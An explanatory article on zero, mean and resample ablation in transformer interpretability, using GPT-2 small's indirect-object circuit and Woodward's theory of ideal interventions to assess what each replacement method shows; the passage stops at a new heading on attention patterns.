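# Zero, mean and resample ablation compared with ideal interventions

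## What it means to knock out a network component

Ablation is a method for finding out what one part of a neural network contributes. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces that part's output midway through the run, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the final output with what the unmodified network produces on the same input. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

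Knocking out a network component means replacing its output, usually with zeros, an average, or the component's output on a different input. The choice of replacement can change what we conclude about the component.

### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 numbers. The vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and a series of layers then adds to it. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block.

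An attention layer consists of several heads, twelve of them in GPT-2 small. For every position in the text, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and on each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of vectors it computes from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Heads are therefore the parts that carry information from one token to another. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each of them through a nonlinear function, multiplies the result back down to 768 numbers and adds that to the stream. Each of the 3,072 numbers, after the nonlinear function, is the activation of one neuron. For a whole layer:

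stream after the layer = stream before it + sum of the heads' outputs + output of the MLP block

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream's value at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this fact. A later component (a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or any other part whose output a researcher can replace) receives only this total, rescaled by a normalisation step, with no record of which earlier component contributed what. After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

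### Indirect object identification

The most studied example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. A simple rule is enough to find it: drop the name that occurs twice and output the other.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling the gaps with common first names, places and objects. Every filler was one token long, so within a template each grammatical role always falls at the same position. Researchers label the prompts by the order of the names, with A for the indirect object and B for the repeated subject. The last letter of the label stands for the name the model should answer with.

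| Form | Example prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| ABC | When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to | none |

The ABC prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names. No name occurs twice, so the rule does not apply. These prompts supply replacement values.

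Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. The ratio of the two names' probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference, so a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

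They then looked for the circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. In a graph of the network with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another, a circuit is a subgraph. Theirs contains 26 attention heads, and its main path has three stages. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the next heads' attention to "John". Name Mover Heads, at the end of the prompt, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The 26 heads, counted only at the positions where they act, make up 1.1% of the network's (head, token position) pairs.

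Everything outside a circuit is its complement. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, so the complement in their tests is the remaining pairs of head and position, and the MLP blocks keep running. They acknowledge that knocking out all the MLP blocks after the first leaves the model unable to do the task.

### Setting an activation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write ablation in the notation of causal inference:

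F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã))

Here M is the network, x the input, a an activation, ã the value that replaces it, and F the ablated network. The "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to ã, whatever the earlier layers computed, rather than observing that it has that value. The program runs M on x until it reaches a, overwrites a with ã, and computes every later component from the altered stream. This leaves everything upstream of a unchanged but can change anything downstream, including components the researcher had no interest in.

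The same notation covers ablating many activations at once. To knock out a circuit's complement, the program sets each activation outside the circuit to its own replacement value in a single run.

The software accepts any vector of the right length as ã, but a transformer has no setting that represents a component's absence. As Wang and colleagues point out, deleting a node amounts to setting its output to 0, because a sum with a term missing equals a sum in which that term is zero. Zero is a value like any other, and since the later layers were trained while the head was adding its usual vectors to the stream, nothing in training necessarily made a zero vector mean "no head here". A researcher could remove the head and retrain the network, but would then be studying a different network.

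So a value has to be chosen, and three choices are in common use:

- Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference distribution, which is a set of inputs the researcher picks.
- Resample ablation replaces the activation with the one the component produces on another input, x′.

Resample ablation, also called activation patching, has two versions. In paired resampling, x′ is an altered copy of the same prompt, such as an ABC version of a Mary-and-John sentence. In independent resampling, the researcher draws x′ at random. Other options include adding random noise and searching for the constant that does the least damage. Researchers have not yet settled which value is right. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on circuits in language models, uses zero ablation in its main experiments and then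 repeats them with mean ablation, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

### What a replacement deletes and what it inserts

Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on the input of interest and 10 and 12 on two other inputs. Zero ablation replaces the 8 with 0, mean ablation over the three inputs replaces it with 10, and resample ablation from the other two replaces it with 10 or 12. All three methods remove any information the neuron gave later layers about the input of interest, but those layers then compute with the replacement value. That value may be one the neuron takes on another input, such as 12, or one it takes on none of the three, such as 0.

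Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing is the insertion of information by the replacement value. The inserted information may lead the network to treat the input as a different one. It may also contradict what the untouched components still carry, so that the network processes a combination that did not occur in training and produces later activations that training did not constrain.

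On the Mary-and-John prompt, a Name Mover Head adds a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". Replacing that vector with the head's output on the Gary-and-Nora prompt removes this support for "Mary", but it also adds a vector that favours a name from that prompt, while the rest of the residual stream still represents a scene with Mary and John. If the answer changes, the cause could be the missing support for "Mary", the new name, or the conflict between that name and the scene.

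An argument from Li and Janson helps separate the effects. Suppose two replacement values are both independent of the input. Both then delete all the information the component carried about that input. If one lowers the logit difference by 3 and the other by 1, the extra 2 must come from what the worse value inserted, since deletion was complete in both cases. This gives only a lower bound on spoofing, because the milder value may also be inserting something.

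The argument does not apply to paired resampling, because an ABC prompt built on the same template shares most of its words with the original. The replacement therefore still depends on the input and deletes less, which is often the aim. Miller and colleagues observe that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve what is constant. The names vary among the ABC prompts, while the grammar of a given template stays fixed. Averaging a Name Mover Head's output over these prompts therefore removes the information about which name to output but keeps the information that a name should come next.

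This is also why Wang and colleagues did not average over the ABBA and BABA prompts. Each of those prompts repeats a name, so the average would still carry the information that a name is duplicated, which is half the solution. They computed the averages separately for each template because the grammatical role of the word at a given position differs between templates. Circuit researchers still use this method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for example, takes its averages per template and per position over 128 ABC prompts.

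### Faithfulness

Ablation can test a circuit in two ways. Knocking out the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and knocking out the rest of the model should preserve it. Faithfulness measures how well the behaviour survives the second test. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran an extreme version of that test on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. At the position being predicted, he kept eight components (neurons and single channels of attention heads) and set all the others to zero, and the model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components instead did not preserve the token in any of 115 predictions.

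For the indirect object task Miller and colleagues express faithfulness as the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = 100 × (average logit difference with the complement ablated) ÷ (average logit difference of the full model)

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 11, a difference of 4. With the complement ablated, the logits are 13 and 10, a difference of 3, so faithfulness is 75%. A score of 100% means that the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model. If the ablated logits were 12 and 7, the score would be 125%, and the circuit would favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. If they were 9 and 10, the score would be −25%, with "John" ahead. Faithfulness depends only on the difference between the two names' logits, so logits of 5 and 1 would also score 100%, even if a third word had a higher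 logit than both.

Definitions of faithfulness vary a little. Wang and colleagues used the distance between the two averages, which for their circuit was 0.46 out of 3.56, or 87% recovered in the terms above. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the model's score with everything ablated from both the numerator and the denominator, so that the measure excludes what an empty circuit would achieve. If that baseline were 1 in the example, faithfulness would fall from 75% to (3 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or 67%.

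### Belonging to a mechanism

Researchers overwrite a part of a network to test whether it belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects this practice to an older literature on mechanistic explanation, which explains a phenomenon by the organised causal interactions of parts. The best-known test for which parts count is the mutual manipulability account from the philosopher Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). On this account, a part belongs to the mechanism if one can change the behaviour by changing the part and change the part by changing the behaviour. Craver requires both manipulations to be ideal interventions in the philosopher James Woodward's sense, which roughly means that an intervention on X may affect Y only through X.

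Ablation is the usual way to carry out the first half. For the second half, a researcher changes what the network as a whole is doing, say by switching from an ABBA prompt to an ABC prompt, and looks for a change in the head's activation. Either half alone can mislead. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's example of blood flow in the brain. Blood flow rises when a person performs a cognitive task, but preventing the rise does not prevent the performance, so Craver rules it out as a component of the mechanism. A head that is active on every Mary-and-John prompt could likewise play no part in the mechanism.

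Philosophers have objected to the second half. A behaviour cannot change without a change in some of its parts, so any manipulation of the whole also affects the parts directly, and an ideal intervention on the whole is impossible. In 2021 Craver and his co-authors answered with a revised test that treats the behaviour as a relation between an input and an output. One checks whether blocking the part while supplying the input changes the output, whether stimulating the part produces the output, and whether supplying the input alone activates the part.

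Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns the relation of part to whole into ordinary causation, and that a part can fail the test and still belong to the whole. Removing one kidney, for example, changes little because the other compensates. Neither objection seriously undermines the use of ablation in networks, where researchers are looking for ordinary causation between a head and an output. But as the kidney example shows, an ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the component plays no role.

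The revised test also requires that the part's activity under manipulation be of the same kind as its activity when the input alone drives it, and that the two ranges overlap. Setting a neuron to 0 probably fails this condition if its activity normally stays between 8 and 12.

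## Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention, applied to ablation

Craver's test for whether a component belongs to a mechanism requires ideal interventions in Woodward's sense. Roughly, an ideal intervention on X may affect Y only through X. This rough definition is not enough to determine whether zeroing an attention head, or replacing its output with its output from another prompt, is an ideal intervention. The full definition has four conditions, and whether an ablation meets them depends on what X is and where the replacement value comes from.

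### The four conditions

Woodward's theory distinguishes causation from correlation. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) gives the example of a barometer. When air pressure falls, the barometer's reading drops and a storm often follows. Turning the dial by hand doesn't change the weather, so we know the reading doesn't cause the storm.

Some ways of turning the dial would be misleading, though. Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure every morning and turns the dial to match. Low readings would still go with storms, even though the experimenter has complete control of the dial. Woodward's conditions rule out manipulations like this one. He gave their best-known form in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, and Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, quote it in full. X is the variable under test, Y is its possible effect, and I is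 whatever the experimenter uses to change X. In plain words, and with short names for convenience, the conditions are:

- Control: I causes X.
- Override: for some settings of I, X stops depending on its usual causes and depends only on I.
- Single route: every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- Independence: I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a path around X.

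Baumgartner and Drouet's example of a good intervention is a coin toss that decides which patients receive a drug, whatever the patients or their doctors would have preferred. The toss affects health only through the treatment, and it does not favour patients who were going to recover anyway. The experimenter who matches the dial to the air pressure violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a violation of the single-route condition in which receiving a drug may lead patients to expect a recovery, and the expectation may help them even if the drug does nothing.

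Woodward uses the four conditions to define a cause. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The full definition also specifies which other variables to hold fixed. An intervention on X is always defined with respect to a particular Y, so the same manipulation can meet the conditions for one effect but not for another.

Woodward defined ideal interventions for causal claims in general. Where no source is named below, the application to ablation is an inference from his wording.

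### Ablating a component's whole output

Let X be a component's full output at one position, such as the vector a Name Mover Head adds to the residual stream at the end of the Mary-and-John prompt. Let Y be the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and let I be the setting that determines what the program writes in place of that vector.

The edit then meets three of the conditions exactly. The program overwrites the vector, so it controls X. It discards whatever the head computed from the earlier layers, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. It changes nothing else in memory, so the edit can affect the logits only through X.

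One argument is that ablation is an ideal intervention by construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes an intervention as removing a variable from its old mechanism and setting its value "while keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed". In a causal model, this means replacing the equation for X with "X = x" and leaving the other equations alone. A researcher who edits an activation does the same thing to a running program. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds a formal theory of interpretability on this correspondence. It proposes treating "activation patch" as a synonym for "interchange intervention", an operation that gives part of a causal model the value it has on another input.

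Networks also avoid a problem that arises in other experiments. Baumgartner and Drouet point out that Woodward's definitions alone cannot establish that something is an intervention. An intervention I on X must cause X, and showing that it does requires an intervention on I. Showing that this second manipulation is an intervention requires a third, and so on without end. In practice, people stop the regress by relying on causal knowledge from elsewhere. A researcher who gives patients an antidepressant to test whether depression causes insomnia needs to know beforehand that the drug does not itself make people sleepy, and may be wrong about that.

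For a neural network, the prior knowledge comes from the program that runs it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls neural networks complete causal graphs, meaning that the graph fully accounts for how any valid input becomes an output. A researcher can therefore trace every path from an edit to the logits and check that each one passes through the edited activation.

Ablating an early head also changes the activations of many later components, which Woodward's conditions allow. Under his 1997 definition, an intervention on X may change any variable that lies causally between X and Y, and a later head that reads the edited residual stream lies between them. Heads in earlier layers, and other heads in the same layer, keep the values they had on that prompt.

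The 1997 paper also requires that the intervention leave the relationships between Y and its other causes unchanged. Editing an activation does not change the network's weights, so each later component still computes the same function of its inputs. Another component's effect on Y may depend on X, as it may in any nonlinear system, but the equations stay the same.

### Ablating one piece of information

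Researchers usually want to know what information a head's output vector carries, as well as whether the vector affects the answer. One such claim is that a Name Mover Head copies the name "Mary" to the end of the prompt. Here X is one piece of information that the head carries, and the head may carry other information too.

Suppose the head's vector raises the logit of every name by 3, because a name should come next, and raises the logit of "Mary" by a further 2. With the head intact, "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has 11. Zeroing the head removes both contributions, which leaves "Mary" at 10 and "John" at 8. The logit of "Mary" falls by 5, but only 2 of that comes from losing the copied name. If X is the copied name and Y is the logit of "Mary", the edit also changes Y by removing the boost to every name, which is a route that doesn't go through X, so it fails the single-route condition.

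The logit difference, however, has fallen from 4 to 2, entirely because the copied name was lost. Losing the information that a name comes next doesn't affect the difference, because that information raised both names equally. With the logit difference as Y, the same edit therefore passes. A researcher can sometimes make an ablation pass in this way, by choosing a better measure of behaviour. This works fully only if the head's contributions simply add, as they do here. Often they won't, because the normalisation step rescales the whole stream and later components may read both kinds of information.

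Baumgartner and Drouet mention a similar dispute between Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet over whether life can arise spontaneously from lifeless matter. To remove living things from air, experimenters heated it, passed it through sulphuric acid or filtered it through cotton. A believer in spontaneous generation could reply that the treatment had also destroyed some lifeless ingredient that life needs to arise. If so, the lack of growth afterwards would not show that growth came from living things in the air. Zeroing a head is open to a similar objection, because it removes the copied name along with everything else the head wrote.

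The problem is common because components tend to do several things. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that single neurons and small groups of neurons often encode several concepts at once, and concludes that ablation studies are a limited way to find out what a part represents. To show that a model uses some piece of information, a researcher has to intervene on the activation pattern that encodes it, which may be only part of one neuron's output or extend over many neurons.

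In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich discuss "fat-handed" manipulations, which change more than their target. On their account, this is a problem when the extra variable could itself cause the effect. Extra changes that cannot affect Y are harmless, so the shared 3 points in the example above don't matter to the logit difference.

Paired resampling gives the researcher more control over what changes. Suppose the replacement for a Name Mover Head's output comes from "When Nora and Gary went to the store, Gary gave a drink to". This prompt differs from the original only in its names, and the repeated name is in the same place, so the replacement should differ mainly in which names it reflects. An ABC prompt with three unrelated names changes the names and also removes the repetition. If a researcher replaces a Duplicate Token Head's output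 with its output on an ABC prompt, either change could affect the answer. So even in paired resampling, the altered prompt has to differ from the original only in the respect under test.

Paired resampling can be this precise because the researcher bases each replacement on the prompt under study, but this dependence also makes Woodward's independence condition difficult to satisfy.

### Where the replacement value comes from

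Zero ablation, mean ablation with a single average over a fixed set of inputs, and independent resampling all meet Woodward's independence condition. The first two insert the same value on every prompt, so that value cannot correlate with anything that varies between prompts. Independent resampling draws a new value each time, but the draw does not depend on the current prompt.

In paired resampling, the replacement value comes from an altered copy of the current prompt, while the rest of the network processes the original. The two prompts share a sentence template, an object and a place, so across a set of prompts the inserted value will correlate with the information the other components carry, much as a barometer's dial correlates with the weather when the experimenter checks the air pressure before setting it.

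As an invented example, suppose a certain head has no effect on the logit difference. The prompts come from two templates, one about a store and one about a school, and the rest of the network produces a logit difference of 4 on store prompts and 1 on school prompts. Suppose also that the head's output, reduced to a single number, is 10 on the altered store prompts and 12 on the altered school prompts. A researcher who pools all the ablated runs will find a logit difference of 4 whenever the inserted value is 10 and 1 whenever it is 12. The researcher could wrongly conclude that raising the head's output lowers the logit difference, when the template determines both the inserted value and the logit difference.

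Holding the prompt fixed prevents the inserted value from correlating with the other causes of Y, because those causes have the same values in each run. On a single store prompt, inserting 10 and inserting 12 both give a logit difference of 4.

Ablation studies normally compare the ablated and unmodified runs on the same prompt, then average the differences over prompts. Each difference is a sound causal comparison, so the average is sound too. It measures the average effect of replacing each activation with the corresponding one from an altered prompt. A researcher makes an error only by comparing outputs across prompts and attributing the difference to the inserted values.

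Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the input and partial if it may depend on the input. Zero, mean and independent resample ablation are total. Paired resampling, which they call counterfactual ablation, is partial. This distinction is close to Woodward's independence condition, though their definition does not depend on his. In a network without random elements, the prompt determines every activation in the unmodified run. A replacement value that is independent of the prompt is therefore independent of all the other causes of the output, so every total ablation meets Woodward's condition.

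Li and Janson's worry about partial ablation differs from Woodward's. They want to know how well the model could do without a component. If the replacement depends on the prompt, it may carry useful information about the prompt, which would make the component seem less important than it is. This can happen on a single prompt, where the correlation problem does not arise.

They also class the addition of random noise to an activation as partial. Noise departs from Woodward's conditions in another way, because it does not override X's usual causes. The activation becomes its original value plus noise, and the original value still depends on the earlier layers. Noise does meet the independence condition, since the researcher draws it without regard to the prompt. Baumgartner and Drouet, citing work by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines, call such manipulations soft interventions. They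 regard override as the least important of the four conditions, since soft interventions can still reveal a good deal about causes. A researcher who adds noise to a head and sees the answer change has good evidence that the head's output affects the answer, although some of the head's information about the prompt probably got through.

The per-template averages that Wang and colleagues used are a borderline case between total and partial ablation. All prompts that share a template get the same replacement, so the ablation counts as total within a template. Over the whole set of prompts, the replacement depends on the input through the template, so the ablation would be partial under Li and Janson's definition.

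| Replacement | Overrides the component's usual causes | Independent of the rest of the network across prompts | Total or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Yes | Yes | Total |
| One average over a fixed set of inputs | Yes | Yes | Total |
| A separate average for each template | Yes | Only within a template | Total only within a template |
| Independent resampling | Yes | Yes | Total |
| Paired resampling | Yes | No | Partial |
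| Added noise | No | Yes | Partial |

Replacing many activations in one run, as in knocking out a circuit's complement, introduces a further complication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a test for direct causation, in which one changes X while holding the other variables fixed, needs a separate intervention on each variable, and these interventions must be independent of one another. If the program takes every replacement activation from one randomly drawn input, the replacements are independent of the current prompt but not of each other. The researcher can still attribute the change in the output to the complement as a whole, but not to one head in it, because the value inserted for that head correlates with the values inserted for the others. Zeros, fixed averages, and activations drawn from a different input for each component avoid this problem.

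### Values the component never takes

Woodward's four conditions concern how X gets its new value and don't require that value to be one X normally takes. An intervention can set a neuron whose activation normally stays between 8 and 12 to 0, or to a million, without violating any of them.

Woodward remarks in his 1997 paper that interventions may sometimes be physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the moon's gravity, which causes the tides. There may be no physical process that could change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides in some other way, for example through the gravity of whatever object moved the moon. On Woodward's view, the causal claim is still true because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen to the tides if only the pull changed. With a neural network, by contrast, a researcher can get the answer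 directly by running the program with the edited activation.

At least one source takes the opposite view. Mechanistic Validity's *Woodward Interventionism*, an informal page on an unsigned website, applies Woodward's theory directly to zero, mean and resample ablation, though its account of the theory departs from his own texts. It suggests that zeroing a component may break the single-route condition, because an unnatural value may set off nonlinear interactions in the normalisation step and in the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. On this view, those interactions would form a confounding path. But the normalisation step and the softmax function can respond to the edit only through the edited activation. They are between X and Y, where Woodward allows changes. The edit is therefore still an intervention, though the unnatural value may well make the result hard to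 interpret.

Woodward's test for being a cause is also very easy to pass. As Franklin-Hall (2016) puts it in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, two features are causally related if, in some background circumstance, a possible intervention on one would change the other. She observes that high-level features of the kind studied in biology or psychology meet this requirement as easily as fine-grained physical ones do. Almost any transformer component would meet it too. If a researcher replaced a head's output with a vector a thousand times its usual length, the vector would swamp the rest of the residual stream and almost certainly change the answer. So we can't identify which components belong to a circuit just by showing that they are causes of the output.

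A more useful question is how large the effect is, and that always involves two values of X. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the effect on Y of changing X from x′ to x is

Y(do X = x, B) − Y(do X = x′, B)

where B is the background circumstances, meaning the values of Y's other causes. In an ablation, B is the prompt together with the activations that the edit leaves alone, x′ is the component's normal activation and x is the replacement.

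Suppose the logit difference depends on a neuron's activation as follows, with everything else fixed:

| Neuron's activation | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

If the neuron's normal activation on this prompt is 8, replacing it with 12 lowers the logit difference by 1, and replacing it with 0 lowers it by 3. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes, so the neuron's importance has no single value until we specify the replacement activation.

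In the table, each extra unit of activation between 8 and 12 lowers the logit difference by 0.25, so within its usual range the neuron works against the right answer. Extending this trend down to 0 would predict a logit difference of 6, but the actual value is 1. Someone who only set the activation to zero would see the logit difference drop sharply and might conclude that the neuron's activity supports the right answer.

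Woodward's concept for this is invariance. A generalisation is invariant over a range of interventions if it still holds under them. His example is an equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation may correctly predict the effects of modest changes in either, but it will fail if someone gives the plant far too much fertiliser or heats it to 1,000°C. Woodward does not count this against the equation, because physical laws also have limits. Coulomb's law of electric force, for instance, breaks down at very small distances. An equation explains what happens within its range, and a wider range makes the explanation deeper.

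For the neuron in the table, the rule "each extra unit lowers the logit difference by 0.25" is invariant between 8 and 12, at least at the values tested, and fails at 0. Zero ablation therefore sets the neuron to a value outside the range where the rule describing its ordinary behaviour holds. The result is a fact about the network, but it is a poor guide to what happens between 8 and 12.

The website Mechanistic Validity treats invariance as part of the definition of a cause. In Woodward's definition, a single intervention on X that changes Y is enough for X to cause Y, and invariance comes in degrees. The website recommends adding noise to a component at several strengths, from half a standard deviation of its normal activations up to four, and plotting the damage at each strength. This has some merit, because testing several strengths can show where a relationship breaks down. The website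 reads a smooth, steadily rising curve as a sign of a real causal relationship and a threshold as a sign of a fragile or confounded one. That doesn't follow from Woodward's account, since he points out that nonlinear relationships can be invariant too. For example, a neuron that has no effect when its activation is below 9 and a constant effect above 9 follows a stable rule.

### What mechanistic explanation adds

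An explanation of how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object has to concern what the network does with sentences like the one about Mary and John. Craver's 2007 test, as Craver and colleagues restate it, requires that some change to the part change the behaviour "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". This excludes a head that affects the answer only when the prompt is a string of random tokens. Such a head could pass Woodward's test, which accepts an effect in any circumstances.

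The wording restricts the circumstances of the experiment, but it allows "some change" to the part without specifying how large. Craver and colleagues closed this gap in 2021 with the overlap requirement in their revised test, which they call the matching condition. They explain the need for it with an example from a worm. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes a certain touch neuron fire faster, and overstimulating the same neuron with an electrode can poison and kill it, but brushing cannot kill it. Both causal links involve a change in the neuron's firing rate, but over different ranges, so they do not form one mechanism.

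Zeroing a neuron that normally stays between 8 and 12 leaves a similar gap, but the matching condition doesn't rule out zero ablation in general. Craver and colleagues count deleting or inhibiting a part as a legitimate experiment, and in simple cases they describe parts as either on or off. Whether zeroing a component counts as removing it depends on how the component normally behaves. A neuron that outputs 0 on most inputs and a positive number on a few has a natural off state, which is 0. The neuron that stays between 8 and 12 has no off state, so setting it to 0 pushes it outside its normal range, much as overstimulating it would.

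Craver and colleagues also warn that some parts of a mechanism never vary. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the pedal cranks. It is part of the drive train, since the bicycle won't go without it, but it stays the same however hard the rider pedals. A network component could play a similar role by adding nearly the same vector to the stream on every prompt. Replacing its output with an average, or with its output on another prompt, would change almost nothing, so the component would appear irrelevant, even though zeroing it might ruin the answer. A rule that allowed only natural replacements would therefore have a drawback too, because it could miss necessary components like this one.

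The causal claim drawn from an ablation may be false if the edit removes several pieces of information and the researcher credits the result to one of them, or if the replacement values correlate with the rest of the network and the researcher compares outputs across prompts. Both are failures of Woodward's conditions. An unnatural replacement value does not undermine the causal claim, but it weakens the inference from that claim to the mechanism. If a researcher zeroes the neuron whose output stays between 8 and 12 and the answer changes, this shows that the neuron's output is a cause of the answer. It does not show that the network uses the variation between 8 and 12 to find the right name.

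## Zero ablation

Zero ablation needs no reference distribution and no second prompt, and it meets Woodward's four conditions when the target is a component's whole output. Its weakness is that zero is an unusual output for most components, because their activations vary around a nonzero average.

### The constant and the variation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of the attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, treats a head's output on an input x as the sum of two parts:

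output = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on an input x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a reference distribution and δ(x) is the difference from that average. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

An attention head usually has a nonzero μ because its attention weights add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. In that case, the head often puts its weight on the first token and adds roughly the same vector to the stream every time. Later layers can adjust to this constant during training, and their adjustment stays in place when a researcher zeroes the head.

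A toy network shows the consequences. A signal s is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Component A outputs 4 + s, component B outputs s, and the network computes

answer = ((A − 4) + B) ÷ 2

which equals s. The −4 stands for a later layer that cancels A's constant.

| s | Answer with A set to 0 | Squared error | Answer with B set to 0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.5 | 6.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
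| −1 | −2.5 | 2.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 4.25 | | 0.25 |

With A set to zero, the answer is negative on every input, so it has the wrong sign whenever s is +1. The error is −2 − s/2. The −2 comes from the lost constant and contributes 4 to the average squared error, while the lost signal contributes 0.25. A and B carry the same signal and the network gives them equal weight, yet zero ablation makes A look 17 times as important as B.

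The constant could have been any number. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. If A output 100 + s and the network subtracted 100, the network would compute the same answers from the same signals, but the error from zeroing A would be 2,500.25.

Some heads in trained networks behave much like Nanda's example. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning* examined a transformer that continues number sequences in which each term is a multiple of the previous one plus a constant. Replacing the outputs of first-layer heads with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that the layer acts roughly as a bias term, a fixed number or vector that a network adds regardless of its input.

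Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a more extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which looks at single entries of the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, they found up to four entries per text that were thousands of times larger than the typical entry. The largest averaged about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it hardly depended on the text. They overwrote each of these entries at the layer where it first appears and let the rest of the computation continue. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

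| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive entries set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive entries set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did no damage. The collapse therefore came from losing these constants, and the small variation around them made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues also found that attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that hold the massive entries, which adds a nearly constant vector to the attention output.

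These entries belong to the residual stream, so overwriting them does not ablate a single component. The case is also extreme, and most heads' constants probably matter much less. But it shows that a network can depend completely on a value that carries almost no information about the input. The network needs these entries as the bicycle needs its bottom bracket, and of the two replacements, only zero reveals this.

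### How good is the evidence that zero is noisy?

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation for the Mary-and-John circuit because 0 is "an arbitrary value" and later components might rely on the average activation as an implicit bias term. They add that zero ablation gave noisy results, "perhaps because of this", but give no figures. Miller and colleagues also say that zero ablation is noisy, but they cite Wang and colleagues for this, so the two papers count as one observation.

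Li and Janson estimated the importance of each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, using several ablation methods. They then compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from paired resampling. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for independent resampling, but only 0.590 for zero ablation. They estimated that most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the inserted value, not from the lost information.

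Paired resampling doesn't fully measure importance, though, because it gives a component no credit for supplying a constant. The output it inserts comes from a similar prompt and normally contains the same constant. Zero ablation does credit the constant, so the two rankings would disagree even if both methods worked perfectly. The 4.25 in the toy network, for instance, isn't random, so "noisy" may be the wrong word for a result that mixes a constant with a signal in unknown proportions.

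The mixture still causes practical problems. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the components a task requires. It found zero ablation "too aggressive", since the smaller model had to keep more components to perform well. It suggests that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones into unfamiliar states. If so, some of the extra components serve only to keep the others working normally.

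### Keeping the attention patterns fixed

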